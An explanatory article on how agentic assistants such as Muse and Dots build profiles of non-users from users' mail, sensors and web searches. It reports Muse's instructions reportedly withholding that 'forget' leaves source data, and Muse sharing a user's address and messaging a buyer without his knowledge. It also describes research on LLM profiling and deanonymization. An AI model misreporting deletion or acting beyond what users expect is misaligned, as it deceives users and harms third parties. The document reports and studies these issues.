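# Third-party privacy when personal AI assistants profile the people their users know

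## Assistants that keep records about other people

Third-party privacy in personal AI assistants concerns the people a user knows. An assistant that reads someone's mail, messages and calendar also reads what friends, relatives, colleagues and strangers have written there, and what others have written about them. Those people did not install the assistant, and many will not know it exists. In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI each released an assistant of this kind, which made three questions more pressing: what it may collect about these people, how long it may keep the material and what conclusions it may draw.

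### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot such as the standard version of ChatGPT answers when someone types a question, then does nothing until the next one. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots use the same sort of model but run it in a loop, according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. The model receives a goal and proposes a step, such as searching a mailbox for a hotel booking. Ordinary software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then proposes another step. This repeats until the task is complete or the user has to approve something.

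An assistant agent is an AI system built on a language model that reads a user's data, remembers it and acts for that user with some independence. Research often uses a broader definition. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, also counts purely conversational systems as assistants. The narrower class matters more for third parties because it combines connectors, memory and unattended work.

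A connector is a link that lets the agent read or act in another service. Muse's connectors cover email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and the smart home, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. The user chooses which services to connect and whether Muse may send email or only read it. OpenAI markets many of its connectors as plugins. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list two plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar, available on every ChatGPT plan since 27 October, and a meetings plugin that takes notes on what people say. The meetings plugin deletes the audio once the notes are ready, but the notes remain. Much of what comes through these connectors is other people's writing or speech. Writing about an earlier OpenAI agent in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, the campaign group Privacy International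 asked what would happen to the data of the user's family and employer, as well as the user's own.

An agent's memory is the information it stores and retrieves in later sessions. ChatGPT's memory began as a list of notes that the model wrote during a conversation when given a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and curates memories automatically, so ChatGPT can store a detail about a friend without anyone asking it to. Meta advertises the same ability as a convenience. One example in its *Introducing Muse* (2026) is an agent that remembers the dietary restrictions of the user's friends before sending out dinner invitations. The Associated Press reporter made the more general point that agents perform better the more they know about a user and perhaps about that person's friends, family and colleagues.

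The third ingredient is work done while the user is away. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, and returns to the user when something changes or when it needs approval. Each Dot has its own computer in OpenAI's cloud and makes progress between conversations. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, flag a price rise and look for a better deal. OpenAI also lets a change in a connected app start a task, such as summarizing new information that arrives in a channel.

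An agent working unattended can do things its user does not expect. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent a message from Robb's account saying he was there. Robb knew none of this at the time. KSL reported that Meta later told him the disclosure went back to an "always allow" permission he had granted when he first let Muse into his Marketplace profile. He had assumed that the agent would still check with him. This is one anecdote, and the information was Robb's own, but the mechanism is general. A user grants access once, and the agent uses it many times with nobody watching.

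### How many people use them

Muse opened in the United States on 8 September 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated 10.2 million US downloads, and EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) adds that only 11 other apps had passed 10 million within 40 days of launch.

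Neither number measures regular use. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse retained 30% of its US users after seven days and that Meta was devoting 39% of its advertising spending to Muse in the first weeks of October, so some of the early rush probably reflects promotion. The internal Meta data reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* are a better guide. A few weeks after the launch, more than 4 million people a week were using Muse in some way, and more than 3 million of them were giving it at least one prompt. Those figures predate the launches in Britain, in late November, and in the European Union, which Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced on 7 December. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the service is open only to adults. The EU launch also brought Muse under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's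 main data protection law.

OpenAI first offered Dots on 29 September to subscribers on its Pro plans, which start at $100 a month, and on one of its business plans. The launch excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. On 2 December OpenAI added the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and lifted the European restriction. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots are also on by default for Enterprise customers, whose organisations previously had to opt in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, treats the wider release as a move against Meta. There seems to be no public count of people who have created a Dot, so the list of plans is the only guide to scale.

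These agents must be able to reach information about far more people than use them. If each of Muse's 4 million weekly users had connected an account with mail from 50 other people, the agents would have access to 200 million sets of correspondence. The figure of 50 is a guess, and probably low for most adults' mailboxes. Many of the sets would involve the same people, however, and an agent with access to someone's mail has not necessarily made a record about that person.

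### Users, third parties and profiles

The user is the person who set up the agent and whom it serves. A third party is a person whose information the agent handles but who did not set it up or agree to it. Many third parties are also non-users, people who do not use the product at all, but a colleague with her own Muse account is still a third party to everyone else's Muse. The provider is the company that builds and runs the agent (Meta for Muse, OpenAI for Dots).

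Chen and colleagues argue that the design of most assistants makes little provision for anyone but the user. Under what they call the single-user assumption, information and authority are organised around one person, whose preferences the assistant learns and whose goals it pursues. Even the model's input format typically has a single "user" role for everything a human contributes. One problem in the studies they reviewed is that an assistant may treat a third party's speech as the user's own input. An assistant can also involve people who never use it. It may hold information about them, pick them up through a microphone or camera in a shared room, or send them a message, as happened to Robb's buyer.

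A profile is an organised, lasting record about one identifiable person, including what has been inferred about them. An inference is a conclusion that nobody stated, drawn from other information. For example, an assistant might infer that two colleagues have fallen out because they stopped copying each other into emails. People kept notes on one another long before computers, so one can reasonably ask what a profile adds to older kinds of notes.

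An address book is organised by person, lasts for years, and is now often copied to a company's servers. But it contains only what someone entered, a number and perhaps a birthday, and no conclusions about the person. A diary may contain many conclusions, some of them unkind, but it is organised by date, so collecting everything about one friend means rereading all of it, and a paper diary stays in a drawer. Searching for a friend's name brings together material about one person from a company's index. However, a traditional search mostly points to pages that others have published, and it doesn't leave the searcher with a file on the friend that grows between searches.

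A profile in an assistant agent has all four features at once: it is organised by person, it lasts, it includes inferences, and a company's system holds it. TIME reported in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) that Muse already keeps profiles like this on people its users have mentioned, including non-users. Because a profile is organised by person, a single request can bring up remarks made years apart and across several accounts. How long the profile lasts is also partly outside the user's control. For example, a user can stop Dots and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received.

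The fourth feature may weaken. Muse stores a user's data on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud. In September, Meta promised a version later in the year that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. Meta would then be unable to read the contents, but the agent and the user still could, so the other three features would not change.

No sharp line separates a profile from other stored information. A single memory entry recording that a friend is vegetarian is hardly a profile, but thirty entries filed under his name, with a guess about why he left his last job, clearly form one.

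### Ana, Ben and three requests

An invented case illustrates the questions about consent, law and design that such records raise. Ana has an assistant agent with the features that Muse and Dots share, and she connects it to her email, messages and calendar. Ben, a friend of nine years, has never used the agent and does not know that she has one. The agent can now access everything he has sent her, including his address, his holiday plans, complaints about his manager and a long message from a winter when he was not doing well. It can also access what mutual friends have written to her about him. Over the following weeks, the agent saves some of this to its memory as it handles Ana's requests, three of which concern Ben or people close to him.

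The first is "summarise my last exchanges with Ben". The agent has to work out which addresses and phone numbers are Ben's, search Ana's mailbox and message history for them, and condense the recent threads. These contain Ben's messages and Ana's replies, including anything he mentioned about other people, as well as messages from anyone else in a group thread. All of this was already in her accounts, and she could have scrolled back through it herself. The summary is new, and it may remain available later if the agent's memory draws on past chats. It is useful to Ana because she is meeting Ben on Friday after a busy month, has half-read several of his messages, and wants to know beforehand what he has told her and whether she still owes him an answer about the tent.

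Ana's second request is "remind me to ask about his mother's operation". Ben mentioned the operation in a message to Ana, and the agent needs only the fact that his mother is having it, the date, and perhaps the reason for it. This is health information about someone who may never have met Ana, and who is one step further from the agent than Ben is. The reminder works only if the agent keeps the information until the right day and then acts on it unprompted. A more capable agent might also watch for a message from Ben saying that the hospital has moved the date, and shift the reminder to match. Ana wants the reminder because she forgets such things, and Ben would notice if she did not ask. Remembering a friend's troubles is an ordinary part of friendship, and people have long used calendars and knotted handkerchiefs to help with it.

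The last request is "find out everything you can about Ben's new partner". The agent would begin with Ana's own accounts, where it might find a first name in one of Ben's messages, a surname on a dinner invitation and a remark from a mutual friend. With a full name, it could search the open web for an employer's staff page, social media accounts, local news, old race results and company register entries. KSL quotes Meta as saying that Muse learns about the people around a user from these same two kinds of source, public information and what the user has chosen to share. The agent would then have to decide which of several people with the same name is Ben's partner, and compile what it found into an account of someone Ana may never have spoken to. The request sets no limit, so the length of the search depends on how the provider has built the agent. Ana might be asking because she is cooking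 for the two of them next week and would like something to talk about, because Ben's last relationship ended badly and she feels protective of him, or simply because she is curious.

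## How an assistant builds a profile of someone its user knows

The agent can build a file on Ben without Ana asking for one, either while handling her requests or in the background between them. Designs vary by product, but most of the work consists of six steps: reading, matching, extracting, writing, updating and retrieving. These steps turn a large collection of messages into a file that lets the agent answer a question about Ben in seconds.

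### From a mailbox to a record

Through a connector, ordinary software requests messages from the email service that meet some condition, such as having arrived in the past hour, and passes them to the language model as text. Each email includes the sender's address, recipients, date, subject line and body, often with older emails quoted underneath. Calendar entries include a time, a place and the guests' names. At this point the agent has only text from Ben and about him, not a record of him: his message saying that his mother goes into hospital on the 14th, a thread about the tent, a calendar entry for Friday, a mutual friend's remark that he seems better than last winter. The agent has access only to what reached Ana. If Ben told his sister yesterday that the surgeons had postponed the operation, nothing in Ana's accounts would show it.

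Next the agent has to work out which mentions refer to the same person, a problem computer scientists call entity resolution. It relies mostly on exact identifiers. Ben's email address or phone number is on everything he sends, and Ana's contact list links the two, so the agent can file his emails and texts under one name. Mentions by other people are harder to match because they usually give only a first name. The model then has to infer who is meant from who is writing, who else is in the thread, and what the conversation is about.

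Suppose Ana also has a colleague named Ben, who runs the payroll at her firm and is about to resign. Over a year, "Ben" appears without a surname 50 times in her accounts, referring to her friend 40 times and her colleague ten times. An agent that always picked the likelier Ben would be right 80% of the time, but would put ten remarks about the colleague on the friend's record. Using context should prevent many of these errors, though probably not all, since some messages fit either man ("Ben's not coming on Friday, he's had a rough week"). The agent may also split one person into two, for example by starting a second record when the friend writes from a new address, which leaves both records incomplete. That is mostly a nuisance to Ana, whereas a merged record can attribute the colleague's troubles to her friend, or the reverse.

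The model extracts facts from each matched passage and rewrites them as short statements that make sense without the original message. "Mum's in on the 14th for her hip, dreading it" becomes "Ben's mother has a hip operation on the 14th". The statement is easier to store and search than the email, but it loses the tone and often the doubt, so a joke about quitting can turn into a plan to resign. If Ben forwards an email in which his sister complains about her landlord, the model can wrongly record the landlord as Ben's. By now his record might hold a dozen statements about his address, his job, his manager, his holiday, his mother and the bad winter, and the agent may add its own inferences, such as a guess at what was wrong that winter.

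The agent then chooses which statements to keep and writes them to memory. Depending on the product, memory may be a list of separate entries, a running summary, or a set of text files, one of which can be about Ben. The format matters to him because a file keeps the notes about him together, while a list leaves them scattered until the agent searches for his name. If each entry also has a date and a link to the message it came from, Ana can check a surprising claim. Without the link, nothing in memory distinguishes the false line about the colleague's resignation from the true lines around it.

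Records go out of date, so the agent revises them as messages come in. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant merges related memories and updates outdated details. Revision can correct a mistake, as when the friend writes that he has just been promoted and the agent deletes the line about his resignation. But revision can also reinforce a mistake if the agent consults existing records when deciding whose record a new mention belongs in. Once the friend's record wrongly includes "works in payroll", the next email about payroll and a man named Ben will seem to fit it better. Some facts also stop being true without anyone mentioning it. Ben is unlikely to write to tell Ana that he has felt fine since April, so the note about his winter may stay on his record for years.

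Most of this stays out of sight until the agent retrieves something. When Ana asks for help with a dinner invitation, the agent searches its memory for relevant entries, either by matching names or by comparing the meaning of her request with the meaning of each entry, and adds the best matches to the model's input. The search should return Ben's diet but not his bad winter. However, it ranks entries by how useful they look for the task, not by whether Ben told Ana something in confidence. Retrieval can also expose private information if the agent has mixed up the two Bens. Ana asks it to send Ben a friendly reminder about the payroll forms, and her colleague receives a message that says "I hope your mother's hip is healing well," which puzzles him and reveals something about the health of a stranger's mother.

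### The pages Muse keeps

Muse is the best-documented agent that files its memory by person. Like other assistants, it runs on written instructions that its provider supplies to the model along with the user's requests. TIME reviewed these instructions in October 2026 and found that Muse updates its records every hour on the user and on people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The records cover how the user and the contact met, the interests they share, their disputes, and "tensions and alliances" within the user's social group. Entries about these tensions and alliances need not involve the user. For example, Muse could note that Ben and a mutual friend have fallen out, though neither has ever opened the app.

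WIRED reported on the instructions at about the same time, and Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) relays its main findings. Muse is supposed to keep a page for every person in the user's life, including family, partners, friends, colleagues, collaborators and people the user follows. Taken literally, the instructions would have Muse keep pages even on people Ana follows online who may never have heard of her.

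A page may begin almost empty and fill up over time under six headings. The kinds of detail that Tech Times UK lists include where people live and what they do, birthdays and anniversaries, past trips, resolved conflicts, how close the two people are and what their relationship seems to need. With invented entries of those kinds, Ben's page might look like this after a month:

| Heading on the page | What Ben's page might contain |
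|---|---|
| Facts | Home address; works for a surveyor; vegetarian; birthday on 2 May |
| History | Friends for nine years; walking holiday in Wales; a quarrel over money, since settled |
| The relationship | Close; built on camping and long phone calls; Ben goes quiet when he is under strain |
| In common | Camping; two mutual friends; a dislike of weddings |
| Open Threads | Mother's operation on the 14th; Ana owes him an answer about the tent |
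| Strengthening | Ask after his mother on Friday; offer to bring dinner round on the 14th |

Ana could have written down the facts herself, and an attentive friend would know all of them. The line about Ben going quiet is a judgement of his character that he might dispute if he saw it. In the rest of the page, under "Strengthening", the agent advises Ana on how to treat him, suggesting conversation starters, follow-ups and ways to support him. The advice in the table is kind and rather good, but Ben would probably assume Ana had thought of it herself.

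Tech Times UK reports that, under the instructions, Muse should rely only on the evidence available to it and treat a made-up detail as worse than a blank. The rule is sensible, and the pages will contain fewer fabrications if the model follows it. But it does little about merged records, because the emails about the payroll Ben are real evidence filed under the wrong man. In the same article, Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, regards both correct and incorrect inferences as worrying, for different reasons.

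The instructions are strong evidence of what Meta wants Muse to do, particularly as two magazines describe them in similar terms, but weaker evidence of what ordinary users' pages contain. Language models follow long instructions unevenly, and TIME's analysis did not measure how full or accurate the pages are. A user who has connected nothing to Muse and mentions her friends twice a month will presumably have pages with little in them.

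### Meta's replies

Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. Its spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters most to the user, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be a helpful assistant. The pages draw on emails that Muse has read, so "choose to share" must include the single decision to connect a mailbox. Ana made that decision once, for her own convenience, and did not go through nine years of Ben's emails deciding which ones to pass on.

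The company's second reply is that users stay in control. They decide how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget specific things. They can also open the files Muse writes and export a copy, which Meta says is intentional. Ana can therefore read and correct Ben's page if she knows it exists, but Ben can read it only if she shows him. TIME thought it unclear whether most users know that such pages exist.

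TIME found that asking Muse to forget something does not necessarily erase the message in which the user shared it, and that Muse's instructions tell it not to point this out. If Ana asks Muse to forget about Ben's winter, Muse may delete the entry on his page while her original message stays in the chat. Ben's own email stays in her mailbox in any case. Unless Muse also keeps track of what to leave out, it could add the fact back when it later goes over the same material.

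Meta's third reply is that each user's data sits on a separate virtual machine, and that neither its advertising system nor other people's agents receive it. If so, ten friends of Ben's who use Muse have ten separate pages on him, which nobody combines. This protects Ben, because the combined pages would reveal much more than any one friend knows. It is also awkward for him, because a mistake on one page has to be corrected there, by the friend whose agent made it.

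The separation also depends on the software working. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*, cites a 404 Media report that Meta's engineers had found a serious flaw that could have let a Muse user break into the database beneath the service. Meta reportedly rushed to fix it just before the launch. One insider told 404 Media that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. Wilkins says it is unclear whether the database would have included the pages on friends and family. Finding the flaw before release is partly a sign that Meta's checks work, and one employee's account of colleagues' fears is weak evidence that a breach will happen. Still, the flaw is a reason to read "isolated" as a description of how the system is designed, since the software may not always keep the data separate.

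Some information leaves the virtual machines. Under the instructions that TIME reviewed, Muse agents "teach each other through shared lessons" and are supposed to remove users' names and other identifying details before sharing them. Some lessons cover when Muse's nudges are most persuasive. The company told the magazine that it de-identifies what it learns and uses it to improve the product as a whole, and that the lessons do not pass directly from one virtual machine to another. A lesson about the timing of nudges contains nothing about Ben, but one about handling a particular situation, such as a friend's illness, could include details that identify him even without his name. Because the agents remove identifying details themselves, Ben's privacy depends on how well the model judges what is identifying.

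Data can also reach the company through users' queries. By default, Meta can use the queries people send to its models, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), though users can switch this off. It is unclear whether this default covers passages from Ben's emails that the agent adds to a query, but either way only Ana can opt out.

### Memory in other products

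When Meta gave its earlier chatbot, Meta AI, a memory, the company's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) promised that the chatbot would remember only certain things users told it in one-to-one conversations, and nothing from group chats. It could therefore remember something about Ben only if Ana talked about him in one of those conversations. Twenty months later, Muse could learn about him from his own emails.

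ChatGPT's memory draws on almost as wide a range of material but does not seem to sort it by person. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Neither the original list of notes nor the newer, automatically updated summary has a page for each person like Muse's, although a summary of Ana's life could easily mention Ben's mother. The document does not cover Dots.

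OpenAI's documentation on ChatGPT's memory treats remembered information as information about the user and sets no separate rule for information about anyone else. Ana can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her and inspect the summary, but the summary may omit details that ChatGPT still uses, so she cannot count on it to show everything ChatGPT has retained about Ben. Remembered details can also shape the wording of web searches. OpenAI's example is a restaurant search that reflects dietary preferences, and a search for a table for two might well include Ben's diet along with hers. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off.

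OpenAI's document is franker about deletion than Muse's instructions are. It explains that the "Don't mention this again" option leaves the underlying source in place, and that removing something completely means deleting the saved memory, the chat in which it first came up and any other copy. Disconnecting Gmail stops future access but leaves intact any conversation that has already used Ben's emails. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Removing Ben's information therefore takes Ana several steps, and Ben does not know there is anything to delete.

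The French company Mistral has a narrower rule for its assistant, Vibe. Mistral's *What is the Memories feature?* limits memory to information that users explicitly state in their prompts, and excludes what a prompt merely implies. This would rule out a guess about Ben's state of mind based on Ana's choice of words, but would allow "Ben's mother has her operation on the 14th" if Ana typed it herself. Restricting memory to explicit statements reduces inference and background collection, but it does not distinguish facts about the user from facts about other people.

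For several small vendors, information about other people is the main selling point. Memi's *Privacy Policy* covers a service that stores names, companies, roles and other details about people whom users describe by text message, and can add details from Google Contacts and calendar events. ClawHub's *Relationship Intelligence*, a ready-made set of instructions that users can add to an agent, has the agent encourage the user to supply more details after saving a contact and, unprompted, compare new contacts with earlier ones. These products rely more on what users tell them than Muse does, so the user at least knows that she is making a record. But an agent that asks follow-up questions may obtain things about Ben that Ana never wrote down and would not have thought to mention.

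Folk, another small assistant, displays its memory as a map grouped by people and topics, which makes it easier for a user to see how much it has stored about one friend. It also offers a shared memory for group chats. A member who leaves the group loses access to that memory, but this doesn't remove what he said while he was there. New users can paste in a memory export from ChatGPT or Claude, so Ana can copy notes about Ben to Folk in a few minutes. The first provider keeps its copy unless she deletes it.

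### People within range of a microphone or camera

Everything in Ben's record so far came from text that he or somebody else had written. Chen and colleagues call this information-mediated involvement: a person who does not use the assistant is represented in the user's emails, documents, images or other connected material. They contrast it with sensing-mediated involvement, in which people enter the assistant's view or hearing because they are physically nearby. (The review's three remaining pathways concern people who share an assistant, deal with someone else's, or depend on the same servers as another user.)

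The 58 studies in the review yielded 118 risk instances. Each is a traceable case in which an assistant organised around one user came to involve another person and a risk followed. The studies supported 94 of these with their own evidence, such as experiments or interviews, and the other 24 with argument. The reviewers also sorted the people involved by role, making 123 assignments: 100 to people dealing with an assistant directly, 15 to people involved through sensing, and eight to people involved through information. These figures reflect how much research attention each situation has received, not how common it is. Ben's position must be very common by now, yet the review lists only six studies under the pathway that describes it.

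Meeting note-takers are probably the most familiar sensing products. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) surveys systems that listen to conversations between people instead of conversing with a user. It classes commercial note-takers as "post-hoc" systems, which process a meeting after it ends and send round a summary with a to-do list. Most of the earlier audio systems in the survey first turn speech into text, and some also divide the recording by speaker (diarisation). The language model then works from the transcript.

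Speech is harder to match to a person than email, which includes its sender's address. Diarisation separates the voices in a recording but gives them only labels such as "Speaker 2". To identify Speaker 2 as Ben, the software can use the list of invited guests or the moment when someone says his name, or it can compare his voice or face with a stored sample. Errors in matching carry over into every later step. Chen and colleagues found studies in which assistants credited information to the wrong participant or blended the views of several people. If a note-taker swaps two labels during a call about a camping trip, the assistant may note on Ben's page that he has a bad knee, when another man on the call has it.

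Wearable recorders extend the same process to spoken conversation. Zhu and Callison-Burch mention Bee and Compass, two "lifelogging" products that collect transcripts during the day and produce a summary with suggested tasks in the evening. If Ana wore one to dinner on Friday, she would have a transcript of what Ben said, including things he would never have put in a message. The transcript might also include speech from the waiter and the couple at the next table, who are strangers to her. Local law determines whether she may record any of them. Some designs try to filter out bystanders' speech.

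When a device listens matters a good deal to the people nearby. Some systems listen continuously, and others wait for the user to press a button or for a set condition, such as a meeting in the calendar or arrival in a conference room. In an earlier experiment that Zhu and Callison-Burch cite, agents that waited for the user became active only a fifth as often as agents that were always on, but the amount of sound the microphone picks up may fall by much less. An agent that starts at the press of a button has missed whatever prompted the user to press it, so it may need a rolling buffer, which stores the last stretch of sound and is continually overwritten. The microphone is then on before the user presses the button. Someone sitting opposite would have trouble telling which kind of device it was.

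Smart glasses add pictures to what an assistant can collect. The Zhu and Callison-Burch survey gives Meta's glasses as an example of live translation, and Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent would soon be available on AI glasses. Meta has also begun to sell a small device made for the agent, which *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026) presents as a way to talk to Muse. Such a device does not have to record the room, so its effect on people nearby depends on when the microphone is on and what the software keeps.

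*From Sight to Insight* (Dong, 2025), a talk by a researcher at Meta's Reality Labs that did not represent the company's view, describes an ideal personal assistant that goes beyond voice commands. It would observe what its user does in life, whereas a social network observes what the user reads and posts. Ana does many things with other people. If Muse came to treat the view from her glasses as it treats her email, it could record on Ben's page what he ate at a Friday dinner, whom he brought, and how tired he looked.

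## Inferring unstated facts and researching named people

Most entries on Ben's page restate something he or a friend wrote. The agent can also learn things about him that nobody told it, by inferring them from material it already has or by looking him up on the web.

### Conclusions from scattered traces

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to help her write a sick leave request to her manager. She says nothing about her rank, how she gets on with the manager or what is wrong with her. A language model can still make a reasonable guess at each from her wording and from what it has learned about offices. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a similar request in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*

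*Beyond Memorization* (Staab and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that models can infer unstated facts. According to *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), it showed that they can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from cues spread across several remarks. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A blogger complains about waiting to make a hook turn on the way to work and about the price of a 34D, and mentions watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The blogger never states her sex, age or city, but a model can conclude that she is a woman of 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne, because Melbourne's drivers make hook turns, 34D is a bra size and the series first aired in 1990. Each step could fail, since other places have hook turns and television channels repeat old series.

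The blogger at least wrote the text herself, whereas the cues about Ben in Ana's accounts come from Ben, Ana and their friends. One study in the review by Chen, Lu and colleagues found that an agent with access to a personal archive could combine traces from messages, emails, calendars and documents to draw sensitive conclusions about people connected to the user.

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such conclusions are right. In the study, 465 adults in the United States let an app called PRIVA-SEE read their contacts, calendar, photos and current location. The app sent this data, including up to 5,000 contacts but only ten photos, to two open Llama models and prompted them to draw conclusions about matters such as health, politics and relationships. Each participant then rated five conclusions.

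Participants rated 49% of the conclusions accurate, 17% somewhat accurate, and 31% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. About 8.5% of all conclusions concerned medical conditions, 4.5% religion and 2.4% politics, subjects that Article 9 GDPR protects more strictly than most. Many were at least partly about other people. Nearly a quarter concerned the participant "or someone close to them", and about a tenth concerned a relative or a relationship. The model suggested a pregnancy from a calendar entry consisting of a name and the word "ultrasound". It told another participant, correctly, that they or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition.

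A statement that "you or someone close to you" has a given condition is more likely to be true than it seems. If it covers ten people, each with a 5% chance of having the condition, it will be true about 40% of the time even if the model has no data about them. The statement can still violate someone's privacy, because a phone owner with nine close friends and relatives can often work out which person it refers to.

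The accuracy figures are uncertain for other reasons too. The app showed participants only the five conclusions it expected to be most sensitive, specific and accurate, so the others were probably less accurate. Participants also may not have known whether the conclusions about their friends were true. On the other hand, the system had about three minutes per person, ten photos and no access to email, and its models were well behind the best available in 2026. Radway and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what a large company could do. That seems likely for an agent that reads someone's mail for months, though they did not test one.

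A third of the errors that participants described were wrong assumptions about income, often because the model had assumed that someone had the average wealth of their neighbourhood. In one case the model used a neighbourhood's voting record and reputation to guess at a participant's politics and involvement in the LGBTQ+ community, which is little better than stereotyping. About 12% of the errors were true of somebody else. For example, the model inferred from a photo that one participant owned or rode a horse, but the person in the photo was the participant's daughter.

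### How weak clues add up

Many inferences combine clues that would each prove little alone. Suppose that 5% of people like Ben have a certain health condition, and that Ana's accounts contain three clues. Ben has dropped out of two walking weekends, which is four times as likely for someone with the condition as for someone without it. He keeps mentioning that he is tired, which is three times as likely, and he spends Thursday afternoons at a hospital clinic, which is five times as likely.

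Before any clues, the odds are 1 to 19, because five people in a hundred have the condition and 95 do not. If the clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds by its ratio:

1/19 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 60/19

Odds of 60 to 19 mean a probability of 60/79, or about 76%. The condition now looks probable, although nobody has mentioned it.

Roughly one such conclusion in four is wrong. Suppose that of 10,000 people like Ben, 500 have the condition, and that the three clues turn up in 80%, 60% and 50% of the people who have it and in 20%, 20% and 10% of those who don't, which gives the ratios above. Then 120 people with the condition show all three clues, and so do 38 people without it. An agent that concludes all 158 have the condition is wrong about 38 of them, or 24%. Reading their emails more closely for the same clues would not help, because all 158 people show them. The agent has also inferred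 something about the other 120 that they may have chosen not to tell Ana.

The calculation also depends heavily on the clues being independent, meaning that among people with the condition, and likewise among people without it, showing one clue makes the others no likelier. Ben's clues could easily be related. If he has been driving his mother to appointments before her hip operation, that alone would explain the cancelled weekends, the tiredness and the Thursdays. Clues with a shared cause like this tend to appear together in healthy people, so after the first one the others add little evidence of the condition.

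If the weekends and the tiredness are one clue, the agent should multiply the odds by four for the pair, not by twelve, which makes them 20 to 19, or 51%. If all three clues have a single cause and the agent counts only the strongest, the same emails give odds of 5 to 19, or 21%. The result also depends on the starting rate. For a condition that affects 1% of people, three fully independent clues would raise the probability to only 38%.

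A language model does not normally write out this calculation, and it would have to estimate every number in it. It may simply judge how coherent the story is, in which case a rare condition can seem as convincing as a common one. If the agent then shortens its conclusion to "Ben has the condition" on his page, Ana cannot tell whether the chance was 76% or 21%.

### What an agent can find out about a named person

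The experiments in *Profiling for Pennies* closely resemble Ana's third request, which was to find out everything about Ben's new partner. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built an agent that searched the public web given only a person's name and main affiliation, and they ran it with several commercial models. They tested it first on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, comparing it with human experts, and then on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked every finding about themselves.

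| Who did the research | People researched | Facts found per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Academics | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | Academics | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Academics | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | Academics | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | Mixed volunteers | 68 | 92% | 6 minutes |

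A search with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than $3. The number of facts overstates the intrusion for the academics, because they publish a good deal about themselves and their profiles consisted largely of achievements and online accounts. The volunteers are a better guide to what an agent could find about someone like Ben's partner, and it still found 68 facts about each of them. In one case it used a volunteer's posts about cafés and restaurants to infer their weekly travel between two cities, the location of their family home and roughly how well off they were. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single post contained any of those facts.

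Off-the-shelf products did much worse. GPT-4o with web search and extra reasoning found nine facts per person, 92% of them correct. Meta AI's deep-research mode, which predates Muse, returned 18 per person, and fewer than 1% were correct. The rest were false or were not about that person. A weak agent may therefore give Ana a report that looks complete, and she would have trouble telling it from a good one, since she asked because she knows little about the woman. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the better results probably understate what newer ones can do.

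Pseudonyms have given people some protection because linking an account to its owner used to take skill and patience. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that protection remains by using language models to match accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. With the system set so that 99% of its claimed matches were right, it found 45% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% without language models. On a harder task, linking the same Reddit users across different film forums, it found only 2.8%. The success rate seems to depend heavily on how freely people write about their own lives.

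Wen and Li generated 822 interviews, with names removed, based on real people who had publicised themselves on Reddit, and instructed models to identify the person behind each one. The five strongest set-ups named the right person 47% to 48% of the time. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without web search, using what they had learned in training. The six best set-ups with search also gave useful confidence ratings. Of the names they marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct, compared with 18% to 45% of all the names they offered. These people were easy to find, so the results do not generalise to the wider population.

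The arithmetic behind such identifications is similar to that of Ben's clues. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 people, one in 100 works in a certain trade, one in 50 belongs to a certain club and one in 20 grew up abroad. Each fact applies to at least a thousand people, but if the facts are independent, only about one person fits all three.

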